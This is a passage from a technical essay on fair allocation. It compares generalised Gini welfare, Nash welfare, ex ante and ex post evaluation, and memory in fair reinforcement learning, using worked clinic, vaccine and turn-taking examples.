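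In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) use dominance as a minimum standard of fairness for recommender systems. They call a dominated result unfair because the worse off could have had more without the total falling. Some existing methods fail this standard. For example, when users are recommended to one another, as on a dating site, requiring equal satisfaction can reduce the utility of every user, including the worst off.

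Dominance rules out bad policies but rarely leaves only one. For the clinic, it rules out giving A less than one visit in five, since raising p to 1/5 increases both the smaller utility and the total. From p = 1/5 to p = 1, the total rises while B's utility falls, so no policy dominates another. The choice among these policies depends on whether w1/w2 is above or below 4, so committee members may not need to agree on an exact ratio. If their ratios range from 1.5 to 3, they would all send every visit to A. If their ratios range from 2 to 6, they must decide whether the ratio should be above or below 4. When the policy is a neural network, they can choose the weights after training, since Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train a single network for many weight vectors in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

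Bossert and Dutta extend the test to improvements. Suppose one region moves from (1, 4, 7) to (3, 4, 7) and another from (2, 2, 8) to (2, 3, 9). The changes by rank are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with running totals of 2, 2, 2 and 0, 1, 2. The first region's totals are never smaller than the second's, so it has improved at least as much under all rank weights. Here the agreement does not extend to Atkinson's sums, in which the value of a gain also depends on the starting level.

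### Learning weights from stated preferences

A planner can also choose the weights by asking people to compare allocations. Someone who prefers giving two districts 1 unit each to giving them 0 and 5 has a ratio w1/w2 above 4, and would therefore want equality in the clinic example. Repeating the question with other numbers in place of the 5 narrows the range of possible ratios. With more recipients, each answer still gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy.

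In *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) showed a representative French sample of 1,028 people pairs of income distributions for five imaginary individuals, asked which was less unequal, and fitted rank weights to the answers. Among respondents who passed a comprehension check, the median δ was 2.04 or 2.23, depending on the fitting method, close to the Gini value of 2. Respondents varied widely, and the middle half ranged from about 1.3 to 6.3 by one method and from 1.4 to 5.1 by the other.

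Respondents never had to say how much total income they would give up for equality, because both distributions in each pair had the same total. The survey therefore cannot show that the median respondent would send every clinic visit to A, even though both estimates are below 2.32. The answers also cast doubt on the whole family of weights. When Aymeric and Magdalou estimated each person's weights without assuming a formula, only 10% of respondents by one method and 36% by the other had weights that never rose with rank. Many people did not accept that a transfer in the middle of the distribution reduces inequality if it bypasses the poorest and the richest.

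In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study how many judgements are needed to recover a policy maker's welfare function. They consider power means, a family that includes the utilitarian mean, Nash welfare and maximin but not generalised Gini welfare. A single parameter sets how much priority the worse off receive, and each named individual may also have a weight. For d individuals, the number of pairwise comparisons needed grows as log d if the individual weights are known and roughly as d log d if they are not. Wrong answers increase this number, by a factor of about 1.6 if one answer in ten is wrong and 25 if four in ten are.

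Their tests used realistic utilities for 18 people involved in a food donation service, but a formula with a known parameter generated the judgements. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a welfare function of the assumed form, but they don't show that real officials' judgements follow one. The priority parameter was also harder to estimate precisely from comparisons when it strongly favoured the worse off, the case in which a fairness-minded planner would most want precision.

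In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked real people to compare the results of whole heart transplant allocation systems on six measures, such as life years gained and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. Earlier surveys had asked which of two patients should come first. The weights apply to these measures rather than to ranks, but a planner could present sorted lists of utilities in the same way. The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, needed about 40 comparisons each. The fitted weights predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions.

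The average weight was 0.37 for life years gained, and 0.09 and 0.10 for the two transplant rates for disadvantaged groups. In a simulation using 2019 data, a policy optimised for these averages achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current US rules. The current rules were not designed to maximise this score, so the comparison favours the new policy. A simple rule that gave each heart to the patient with the most life years to gain reached 92%. The elicited weights added little to that score, but they raised the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 61% to 66%.

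Averaging people's weights, as Zilberstein and colleagues do, is riskier when a small change in the weights can abruptly change the allocation. Suppose three panel members in the clinic example choose a w1 of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.6. The allocation switches to equality at 0.8, so two of the three want equality. But the average is 0.77, so every visit goes to A.

Sometimes the planner must also infer the recipients' utilities from their choices, and then the number of questions per person matters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes theoretical results showing that if each person compares only one pair of options, the planner cannot tell which option is best under a more egalitarian objective, however many people take part. If each person makes two comparisons, and the structure of preferences meets some conditions, the planner can work out how preference types are distributed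 in the population and then optimise any welfare function.

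## Deciding what to equalise: each round, the total, or the expected total

Rank weights apply to a list of utilities, so the planner of a programme that runs for months also has to decide which utilities to list. These could be each recipient's gain this week, their total gain by the end of the year, or their expected total gain before anyone draws lots. This choice can change the best policy even when everyone agrees on the weights.

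Suppose one indivisible unit, such as a nurse's only spare visit, goes to either Ann or Bob each week for two weeks. A unit is worth 1 to whoever receives it. Welfare puts a weight of 3/4 on the utility of the worse off and 1/4 on that of the better off, so it equals the mean utility minus a quarter of the gap between their utilities.

### Weekly scores and totals

If the planner scores each week separately, the utilities are (1, 0) or (0, 1). Welfare is 0.25 in both cases, because whoever receives the unit is better off that week and their utility has a weight of 1/4. The two weeks therefore add up to 0.5 whether Ann and Bob take turns or Ann gets both units. If the planner scores the totals instead, taking turns gives (1, 1), with welfare 1, while giving Ann both units gives (2, 0), with welfare 0.5.

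Scoring each round separately can also favour the worse plan. In an example adapted from *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025), Ann and Bob divide a cake and a doughnut every round, one item each. Both value the doughnut at 0.5, but the cake is worth 0.2 to Ann and 0.3 to Bob. A round scores 0.35 if Ann gets the doughnut and 0.275 if Bob does, so Ann gets it every time. After ten rounds, Ann's total is 5 and Bob's is 3, with welfare 3.5. If Ann had taken the doughnut only six times, both totals would have been 3.8, and so would welfare.

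### Adding chance

The planner could also toss a coin, and could then score the totals in two ways. One is to average each person's total over the possible outcomes and apply the weights to those averages, which gives the welfare of expected totals. The other is to apply the weights to the totals in each outcome and then average the scores, which gives expected welfare. Economists call the first view ex ante, meaning before the uncertainty is resolved, and the second ex post, meaning after it is resolved.

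| Plan | Sum of weekly scores | Welfare of expected totals | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units to Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One coin toss for both weeks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A coin toss each week | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Taking turns | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Under each of the last three plans, Ann and Bob each expect one unit, so the welfare of expected totals is 1. The plans differ in the totals Ann and Bob actually receive. A single toss for both weeks always gives (2, 0) or (0, 2), each with a welfare of 0.5. A toss each week gives one of those outcomes half the time and (1, 1) the other half, so the average welfare is 0.75.

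Expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of expected totals. Generalised Gini welfare pairs the largest weight with the smallest utility, and no other pairing of weights with recipients gives a lower sum. Take the pairing that fits the expected totals and keep it fixed. The average of this fixed weighted sum over all outcomes is the welfare of expected totals. In each single outcome, however, the pairing that fits that outcome gives the same sum or a lower one. Writing X for the list of totals, W for welfare and E for the average over chance,

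E[W(X)] ≤ W(E[X])

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for every concave function, meaning one whose value at an average is at least the average of its values. The two sides are equal if one ranking of the recipients fits every outcome, so any gap arises only because who ends up ahead depends on chance.

That gap can reverse a decision. In *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) imagine a country with two sectors of equal size, where everyone earns $1,000 a month without foreign trade. With trade, one sector still earns $1,000, while the other earns $1,500 or $600 with equal probability, depending on world demand. Expected wages with trade are therefore $1,000 and $1,050. With a weight of 3/4 on the lower wage and 1/4 on the higher, the welfare of these expected wages is 1,012.5, so trade is better than no trade, which gives 1,000. But if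 welfare is calculated from realised wages, it is 1,125 in the good case and 700 in the bad one, an average of 912.5, so trade is worse. Gajdos and Maurin cite Roger Myerson's conclusion that a planner must choose both a welfare function and when to evaluate people's utilities.

Over many rounds, the gap depends on how often the lottery is redrawn. If Ann and Bob toss a coin every week for a year, their totals differ by 5.7 units on average, and expected welfare is 24.6, compared with 26 for taking turns. If a single toss decides the whole year, expected welfare is 13. The welfare of expected totals is therefore a reasonable guide to the outcome when luck is independent from week to week, but not when early luck affects later weeks.

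Pardeshi and colleagues apply the welfare function to each round's expected utilities. They reject realised utilities within a round because everyone who receives nothing has zero utility, which makes several welfare functions uninformative. Expected utilities suit a planner who will repeat the same lottery every round, but they mislead one comparing a lottery with a rota. On this measure, a weekly coin toss scores 0.5 a week and a fixed rota only 0.25, although the rota guarantees equal totals and the toss only makes them likely.

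### Whether a fair lottery is enough

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a planner with one prize and two people who have equal claims to it. Diamond held that tossing a coin is better than giving the prize to one of them outright. Expected welfare is the same in both cases, since one person ends up with the prize and the other with nothing. Someone who shares Diamond's judgement has a reason to care about expected totals.

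Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, replies that if a fair chance matters, the planner should count having had one as part of each person's utility. He also argues that the ex ante view can lead a planner to approve a change that is sure to end in disaster. Suppose climate change will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse, and that either way the distribution will be much worse than today's. Everyone's expected utility may still be unchanged, so a planner who looks only at expected utilities would call the change harmless while knowing that it will end badly. The single toss for both weeks has the same flaw on a small scale, since it scores 1 but both of its possible results score 0.5.

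Another objection is that, on the ex ante view, the planner can never stop tossing the coin. Once Ann has won, Bob has no chance left, and a new toss would make their expectations equal again. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered in 1992 that the planner can compute expected utilities at one relevant time and let later decisions depend on the past. On their account, Bob is not owed another toss because he has already had a fair chance. The reply works, but it requires the planner to stand by a plan that may look wrong later.

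The ex post view also has a drawback, since it can rule out gambles that everyone concerned wants. One coin toss for one unit has an expected welfare of 0.25, so a planner who maximises expected welfare would rather give Ann and Bob 0.3 each for certain, even though each expects 0.5 from the toss. Fleurbaey defends this choice by arguing that they prefer the toss only because they don't know how the coin will land. A fully informed observer would see that one of them will end up with nothing, and the planner may give priority to what that person would want if informed. This is a good reason to accept some loss for a sure result, but whether it justifies losing 40% of the benefit, as here, depends on how bad it is to end up with nothing.

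One of Fleurbaey's theorems supports expected generalised Gini welfare in particular. It starts from these requirements:

- If one option turns out at least as well as another in every outcome, it is at least as good overall.
- If the recipients keep the same ranking in every outcome of each option, the planner respects their expected utilities.
- Names do not matter, and small changes in utility never make the ranking of options jump.

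Only positively weighted sums of the expected utility at each rank satisfy all of them. Adding a preference for equality makes the weights fall with rank.

The second requirement rules out Atkinson's sums. Suppose a gamble gives Ann and Bob either 4 each or 0 each, with equal chances. It creates no inequality, and each expects 2. A planner who adds up square roots of utility scores the gamble below a sure 1.5 each, and so overrides what both would choose without making them more equal. Under generalised Gini welfare, the gamble scores 2 and the sure plan 1.5.

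Even with the theorem, the planner's judgement of one person's gamble still depends on what other people have. Suppose Bob has 2 for certain, and Ann chooses between a sure 2 and an even chance of 0 or a larger prize. Ann breaks even at a prize of 4, but a planner who puts weights of 3/4 on the worse-off person and 1/4 on the better-off person requires a prize of at least 8. If Bob had 0 instead, the planner would agree with Ann that 4 is enough. Fleurbaey regards this as the hardest problem for the approach, and shows that small changes to it do not solve the problem. If the planner respects the expected utilities of any group that shares a risk equally while everyone else faces none, and also meets the requirement about options that turn out better in every outcome, the result is again a weighted utilitarian sum.

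### Combining the two views

In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) proposed a family of measures that can take both views into account, including an average of the two. Gajdos and Maurin retell their argument with three policies for two people, all three depending on the same coin toss.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Welfare of expected utilities | Expected welfare | Average of the two |
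|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fair lottery | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Fixed winner | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Many people would rank shared luck above the fair lottery and the fair lottery above the fixed winner. Each of the two pure views ties two of these options, and only the average gives the full ranking. In the two-week example, the average ranks taking turns first (1), then a toss each week (0.875), one toss for both weeks (0.75) and giving both units to Ann (0.5).

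Gajdos and Maurin support such compromises with axioms. The decisive one says that an option is strictly better than another if every person's prospects and the distribution in every outcome are at least as good, and at least one of these is better. Taking turns and the single toss for both weeks offer everyone the same expected total, so a planner who uses only expected totals ranks them equally, even though taking turns gives a better final distribution however the coin lands. Tossing a coin for one unit and giving each person a quarter of a unit for certain both produce welfare of 0.25 in every outcome. A planner who uses only expected welfare therefore ranks these two equally, although both people expect twice as much from the toss. With a few further conditions, an option's welfare must lie strictly between the welfare of its expected totals and its expected welfare whenever the two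 differ.

Fleurbaey objects that a mixture has the faults of both views, as the example shows. On the average measure, one toss for both weeks scores 0.75. A planner would therefore choose it over a sure 0.7 each, although both possible results of the toss score only 0.5. The same planner would reject the toss for a sure 0.8 each, although Ann and Bob both expect 1 from it. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations*, instead start with the generalised Gini welfare of average allocations and add a term for how people's outcomes move together. The planner can then favour shared luck, prefer a lottery to a fixed unfair allocation, and prefer certain fairness to fairness only on average.

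When a resource is shared round by round, the planner can meet Diamond's concern more simply by maximising expected welfare and drawing lots only between plans that tie. With one prize, the planner tosses the coin. With two weekly units, Ann and Bob take turns and toss for who goes first. The lottery does not reduce expected welfare, and nobody has to decide how much a fair chance is worth.

### Remembering who has received what

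To maximise expected welfare, the planner needs to remember who received earlier units. If a coin toss gave Ann the first unit, Bob should get the second, and if it gave Bob the first, Ann should get the second. Week 2 is otherwise identical in the two cases, so a policy based only on the current situation cannot choose the right person in both.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how much welfare can fall when a planner forgets past allocations. First, one of n recipients, chosen at random, gets 1 unit. The planner then chooses one recipient to leave out and gives 1 unit to each of the others. A planner who remembers who got the first unit leaves that person out, and everyone ends up with 1. A planner who does not remember has a 1/n chance of guessing correctly, and a wrong guess leaves somebody with 0, which makes Nash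 welfare zero. Expected Nash welfare without memory is therefore 1/n, or 0.1 with ten recipients. Generalised Gini welfare falls much less. A wrong guess lowers it by the difference between the largest and smallest weights, so with Gini weights and ten recipients its expected value without memory is about 0.84.

The standard remedy is to treat each recipient's running total as part of the current state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) then defines the reward for an action as the increase in welfare it causes. In the two-week example, the first unit raises welfare from 0 to 0.25. The second adds 0.75 if it goes to the other person and 0.25 if it goes to the same one. These increases add up to the welfare of the final totals, so ordinary methods for Markov decision processes apply, as do algorithms that track past rewards.

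Expected welfare and the welfare of expected totals are easy to confuse. Siddique, Li and colleagues argue that fairness requires maximising the welfare of expected totals, and criticise earlier work for using expected welfare. But the rewards they define add up, on average, to expected welfare, so their theorem supports the objective they reject. The exception is when chance never changes the ranking of recipients, because the two objectives are then equal.

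If one unit a week goes to one of ten recipients for a year, about 17 billion lists of running totals are possible. With generalised Gini welfare, the planner can store each recipient's lead over the worst off instead of the totals, because adding the same amount to everyone doesn't change which action is best. For Ann and Bob, one number is enough. If the policy keeps the leads small, the memory needed stays small however long the programme runs.

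A planner who maximises the welfare of expected totals needs no such record. Siddique and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and stays the same over time, though it may need to randomise. Tossing a coin each week is one such policy. Without randomness or memory, the planner can only give the unit to the same person every week, which scores half as much.

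### How hard the two objectives are to optimise

Fan and colleagues also prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, even approximately and when nothing is random. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who may value them differently. Earlier work had shown that getting within a certain constant factor of the best Nash welfare in this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do this quickly in every case. Fan and colleagues turn it into a planning problem in which items arrive one at a time and each action gives the current item to one person. A policy is then a division of the items, so any method for finding a nearly best policy would also find a nearly best division.

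This construction works for any welfare function, but the earlier result about dividing items covers only Nash welfare. Finding the exact best policy for generalised Gini welfare is also NP-hard, for a different reason. If two people value every item identically, the total is fixed, and with w1 above w2 the best policy is the one that leaves the smallest gap between them. Finding that policy means determining whether the items' values can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

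Giving each item to whoever is behind can leave totals unequal even when an equal split is possible. If items worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 arrive in that order and Ann goes first in a tie, Ann ends up with 17 and Bob with 13, and welfare is 14. Giving Ann the 8 and the 7 and Bob the rest would leave both with 15 and raise welfare to 15.

The argument does not show that a good approximation is hard to find, and in this example the simple rule already achieves 93% of the best score. If the values are small whole numbers and there are few recipients, the planner can find the exact answer by tracking every possible set of leads. Maximising the total also gives a guarantee for generalised Gini welfare that it does not give for Nash welfare. Siddique, Li and colleagues note that generalised Gini welfare is never less than the smallest weight times the total. It is also never more than the mean, so with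 two recipients and weights of 3/4 and 1/4, a policy that maximises the expected total achieves at least half of the best possible expected welfare. With Gini weights and ten recipients, the guarantee falls to a tenth.

Maximising the welfare of expected totals avoids the difficulty because a lottery can divide the chance of receiving an indivisible item. Tossing a coin for each of the five items gives both people an expected 15 without any search. In general the planner's problem is convex, so any policy that no small change can improve is the best overall. However, actual totals can be far apart. One toss for all five items also gives both people an expected 15 but leaves one of them with nothing. The objective does not distinguish between these lotteries, so a planner who uses it for convenience should compare the expected welfare of their actual totals before choosing one.

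### When to count

Equalising totals also requires choosing a start date and an end date. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for splitting 80,000 vaccine doses between countries A and B. One sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months, then the same to B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but B's people wait longer for protection under the first. COVAX, the international COVID vaccine programme, similarly aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

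Alamdari and colleagues distinguish long-term fairness, which depends only on the final totals, from periodic fairness, which combines checks at regular intervals. Anytime fairness checks after every step. In bounded fairness, an event such as the delivery of another million doses triggers the check. Under the plan that supplies A first, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the running totals score 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 40,000 at the ends of the four months, an average of 20,000. The even plan averages 25,000.

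Regular checks can still miss that the same person is always the one ahead. Over four weeks, a planner could serve Ann, Bob, Ann, Bob or Ann, Bob, Bob, Ann. Both orders get the same scores, because the gap between their totals at the four checks is 1, 0, 1 and 0 either way. But Ann is ahead both times under strict alternation, while each is ahead once in the other order. Alamdari and colleagues suggest first adding up how far each person is above or below the mean at each check, and only then combining the results. Strict alternation gives Ann 1 and Bob −1, and the other order gives both 0.

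Discounting, which gives later benefits less weight, also makes timing matter. If each week counts for 90% as much as the week before, taking turns gives (1, 0.9), with welfare 0.925. A toss each week gives both people an expected 0.95, so the toss now gives higher welfare on expected totals. Many algorithms discount because it makes learning easier, but a planner who uses one for that reason also introduces a bias towards whoever comes first. With averaging over an endless future, unfairness in any finite early period has no effect on the result. A policy that serves only Ann for the first year and then takes turns has the same long-run average as one that takes turns from the start.

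### Making up for past inequality

A planner who equalises full totals must compensate for every past difference. Kumar and Yeoh question this with the case of someone who joins late. If Ann is alone for ten rounds and receives ten units, and Bob then joins, the planner gives Bob the next ten units, so Ann gets nothing for ten rounds because of what she received when nobody else was there.

Their alternative is to discount past benefits. Each round, the planner multiplies every remembered total by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds the new utilities. A factor of 0 gives round-by-round scoring, and a factor of 1 gives full totals. With a factor of 0.9, past benefits lose half their weight in about 6.6 rounds, and with 0.99 in about 69. In the late-joining case, a factor of 0.9 gives Bob five units in a row, instead of ten, before Ann's next turn.

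Kumar and Yeoh cite research in which people judge distant events less severely and forgive old wrongs. That describes how people judge, but a district that a health programme passed over for years could reasonably object that its patients are still ill. A better reason for fading is that benefits wear off, as food does within days and some vaccines do within years. The factor should then match how quickly the benefit wears off. If someone joins late and has no earlier claim, the planner can start both counts on the joining date, which leaves real past neglect on the record.

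Their other reason is computational. They trained a program for a million steps, using either maximin or Nash welfare, to give two units a round to ten recipients, two of whom always benefited greatly. With full totals, it learned fair policies for programmes of up to about 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it did no better than a program without memory. With a factor of 0.99, it handled all lengths. However, a million steps cover only 100 complete programmes of 10,000 rounds, and the program had to work with raw totals that kept growing. The result suggests that such totals can be hard to learn from in a fixed number of training steps, but it isn't evidence that old neglect matters less.

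## Choosing between generalised Gini and Nash welfare

Nash welfare, the product of the recipients' utilities, is the main alternative to generalised Gini welfare for balancing total utility against the utility of the worst off, and it doesn't require choosing rank weights. In the clinic example, a visit yields 4 units in district A and 1 in district B, and A gets a share p of the visits. The product is 4p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Changing the yields only multiplies this product by a constant, so each district gets half the visits regardless of its yield. A planner using the Gini weights for two recipients, 3/4 for the worse off and 1/4 for the better off, sends every visit to A.

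### Changing the unit or the zero

Suppose the staff in A switch to a unit of benefit twice as large, so they record 2 for each visit instead of 4. Nothing has changed for the patients, and a Nash planner still splits the visits equally. But for a planner with Gini weights, moving a visit from A to B now takes only two units from A for each one that B gains. Since B's units count three times as much, the planner equalises the recorded utilities by giving A one visit in three.

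Suppose the planner keeps the original units but adds 1 to both utilities, perhaps to include care that each district already receives from elsewhere. The product becomes (4p + 1) × (2 − p), which is largest at p = 7/8. Gini welfare rises by 1 for every value of p, so sending every visit to A still maximises it.

| Recorded utilities of A and B | A's share under Nash welfare | A's share under Gini weights |
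|---|---|---|
| (4p, 1 − p) | 1/2 | 1 |
| (2p, 1 − p) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| (4p + 1, 2 − p) | 7/8 | 1 |
| (2p, 2 − p) | 1 | 2/3 |

Nash welfare compares percentage changes in utility, so moving a few visits from one district to another raises the product if the percentage gain to one exceeds the percentage loss to the other. These percentages don't depend on the unit of utility, but they do depend on where zero is set. Generalised Gini welfare compares amounts, so it needs a unit that means the same for everyone, but adding the same constant to everyone's utility doesn't change the choice. Adding a constant to only one recipient's utility can change the choice under either objective, as the last row of the table shows.

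Moulin explains in *Cardinal Welfarism* that Nash welfare is the only welfare function independent of the unit in which each individual's utility is measured, while the utilitarian sum is the only one independent of where each individual's zero is set. Independence from units is convenient for programmers because, as Fan and colleagues point out, they need not tune the relative scales of different rewards when they use Nash welfare.

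Nash welfare also removes one reason to misreport. Suppose B's yield is 1 and A reports its own yield. Under Gini weights, A gets every visit if it reports more than 3, and none if it reports less than 1/3. Between those values, it gets a share of 1/(1 + its reported yield). If A's true yield is 2, an honest report gets it a third of the visits, but it could get all of them by reporting 3.1, or 71% by reporting 0.4. Under Nash welfare, A gets half the visits regardless of what it reports. Moulin notes, however, that recipients can still gain under Nash welfare by misreporting their zero. In the third row of the table, B gets one visit in eight. If B hid the care it already receives, it would get five in eight.

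### Choosing a zero

Nash welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash, for his 1950 work on bargaining. If two people bargain and fail to agree, they fall back on the status quo. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over that fallback, which serves as the zero point. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) recommends Nash welfare for sharing public resources such as motorway priority lanes. The fallback there could be a motorway with no priority lanes. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) similarly suggests looking at gains and losses when people start from very different levels.

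Sometimes there is no obvious fallback, and the choice of one can change the Nash allocation. In the clinic, adding a constant b to both utilities raises A's share to (4 + 3b)/8, until A gets everything at b = 4/3. With a large enough constant, a Nash planner behaves much like a utilitarian, because each unit of utility is then nearly the same percentage of everyone's total.

Negative utilities raise the same problem. If two lanes of traffic wait 1 and 4 minutes, the product of −1 and −4 is 4. If they wait 2 and 8 minutes, the product is 16, so longer waits would count as an improvement. The planner can subtract each wait from some maximum instead, but the ranking may then depend on the maximum. For waits of (1, 7) and (4, 5), a maximum of 10 minutes gives products of 27 and 30, so the second pair is better. A maximum of 100 minutes gives 9,207 and 9,120, so the first is better. With Gini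 weights, the second pair is better for either maximum, and also when the planner uses the negative waits directly.

### Four axioms that only Nash welfare meets

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal argument for Nash welfare in Markov decision processes. They adapt axioms that Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura published in 1979, and apply them to recipients' expected totals:

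- **Pareto optimality:** every Pareto improvement raises welfare.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality:** the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each recipient's utilities under the two.
- **Anonymity:** names do not matter.
- **Continuity:** if a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two has the same welfare as it does.

If every state offers at least four actions, any measure that meets all four axioms provably ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare does.

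The second axiom is the main reason the product is singled out, as an example with two recipients shows. Suppose that (2, 1/2) were better than (1, 1). By anonymity, (1/2, 2) would also be better than (1, 1). Going from (1, 1) to (1/2, 2) halves the first utility and doubles the second. Going from (2, 1/2) to (1, 1) does the same, so by the second axiom it must also be an improvement, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning rules out (2, 1/2) being worse, so the two lists must tie. Doubling one person's utility therefore exactly makes up for halving another's, and only the product has this property for every multiple.

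The proof covers positive utilities. When utilities can be zero, Nash welfare fails even the first axiom, because (0, 1) and (0, 2) both have a product of 0. The ratios in the second axiom are also undefined when the policy in the denominator gives a recipient zero utility.

Generalised Gini welfare with positive, strictly decreasing weights meets every axiom except the second. In the clinic example, changing the units of A's yield reverses the ranking of two allocations. With the original units, giving A half the visits scores 0.875 under Gini weights, and giving it a third scores 0.833. If the staff record A's yield as 2, the scores are 0.625 and 0.667. In both cases, raising A's share from a third to half multiplies A's utility by 1.5 and B's by 0.75. Mandal and Gan construct a reversal of this kind for every pair of weights with w1 > w2 > 0.

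### Whether to accept the second axiom

A planner who can compare utilities between people has good reason to reject the second axiom, because it prevents the planner from taking into account who is worse off. In a change from (1, 10) to (2, 6), the worse-off recipient gains 1 and the better-off one loses 4, and many planners would approve. In a change from (100, 10) to (200, 6), the worse-off recipient loses 4 so that the better-off one can gain 100. Both changes multiply the first recipient's utility by 2 and the second's by 0.6, so a planner who accepts the axiom and approves the first change must also approve the second.

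Nash welfare still rewards Pigou–Dalton transfers, because a given amount is a larger percentage of a smaller utility. But the priority it gives to worse-off people depends on these percentages and may not match the planner's views on need.

The axiom is much more attractive when the units are not comparable. If nobody can say whether one person's 10 is more than another's 5, calling either person worse off has no clear meaning. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) explains that the comparisons a planner can make between people determine which welfare functions are admissible. In the case Elokda and colleagues describe, where each person's gains are measurable but not comparable with anyone else's, Nash welfare is the only function that respects Pareto improvements and ranks two allocations by people's rewards under those two allocations alone. This result needs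 a fallback to serve as zero, and without one no function meets the requirements.

The uniqueness theorem is therefore a strong argument for Nash welfare when each person's benefit is measured in a different unit, but it does not show that a planner who has measured everyone's benefit in the same unit should ignore that information.

### Exclusion and guaranteed shares

If any available policy gives every recipient a positive utility, the policy that maximises Nash welfare does too, since a single zero would make the product of utilities zero. Mandal and Gan also prove that this policy gives each of n recipients at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy, as long as maximin can give everyone a positive utility.

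The proof gives an even stronger result. At the best Nash policy, a small step towards any other policy cannot raise the product, so the percentage changes in utility add up to zero or less. If V is a recipient's expected total under the Nash policy and V′ is their total under the other policy, it follows that

V′1/V1 + V′2/V2 + ... + V′n/Vn ≤ n

No term is negative, so none can exceed n. Each recipient therefore gets at least 1/n of what they would get under any other policy, including one designed entirely for them. In the clinic, each district gets half of its maximum: A gets 2 out of 4, and B gets 0.5 out of 1.

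The guarantee relative to maximin cannot be improved in general. If one action gives two recipients (0.0001, 1) and another gives them (0.01, 0.01), maximin always takes the second. A Nash planner takes each action half the time, which gives the first recipient 0.00505, just over half of the 0.01 that maximin provides. The second recipient gets 0.505, about fifty times as much as under maximin.

Generalised Gini welfare can leave someone with nothing unless the weight on the worst off is large enough. Under Gini weights, district B gets nothing, although maximin would give it 0.8. But avoiding exclusion can greatly reduce the total. If a visit to B yielded only 0.001 units, a Nash planner would still send half the visits there, so A would lose 2 units a week and B would gain 0.0005.

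Nash welfare's ban on exclusion also depends on where zero utility is set. If a constant of 4/3 or more is added to both utilities, a Nash planner never sends the clinic to B, because B already has positive utility without any visits. Nash welfare may not help the planner choose when some people must go without, as in the ARMMAN trial, which had too few calls for every mother. If utility counted only the benefit from calls, the product of realised utilities would be zero for every possible call list, so the planner would have to use expected utilities instead.

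### When Nash welfare means equal turns

In the model of Pardeshi and colleagues, where k units go to n recipients each round, maximising unweighted Nash welfare gives everyone the same chance, k/n, however much each would benefit. Rotation is a simple way to give equal turns, but it achieved very little in the ARMMAN field trial. Elokda and colleagues suggest that such trivial answers partly explain why researchers have given Nash welfare relatively little attention. They argue that it becomes more useful over the long run, when people's needs vary from day to day.

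Suppose Ann gains 2 from a slot on any day, while Bob gains 10 on one day in five, at random, and nothing on the others. A daily coin toss gives each of them an average of 1. Maximising Nash welfare, the product of their long-run averages, gives Bob the slot on the days he gains 10 and Ann the slot on the rest, so Ann averages 1.6 and Bob averages 2. Gini weights produce the same policy. But if Bob recorded his gains in a unit twenty times as large, Gini weights would give Ann the slot every day, while the Nash policy would stay the same.

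A Nash planner takes into account how many recipients benefit from the same choice. Moulin's example is a shared radio whose listeners each like one station. A mobile clinic that parks each day at one of two sites and serves the villages nearby works the same way. Suppose four villages are near the first site and one is near the second, and each village gains 1 on a day when the clinic is near. A utilitarian always chooses the first site, while maximin splits the days equally. Nash welfare gives the first site four fifths of the days and the second one fifth, as if each village could choose the site for one day in five. With Gini weights for five recipients, the clinic goes to the first site every day. If three villages were near the first site and two near the second, Nash welfare would give the first site three fifths of the days, and Gini weights would give it half.

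### Envy and equal shares

Two standards of fairness avoid comparing utilities between people. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own, and proportional if everybody does at least as well as they would with an equal split. Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands*, recall a result by Hal Varian. When the planner knows all demands and can divide the resources freely, maximising Nash welfare gives an envy-free, proportional and Pareto-efficient allocation for a large class of utilities. The utilitarian and maximin objectives tend to produce envy.

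Suppose a food bank has 6 units for three sites that need 2, 4 and 12, and each site's utility is the fraction of its need that is met.

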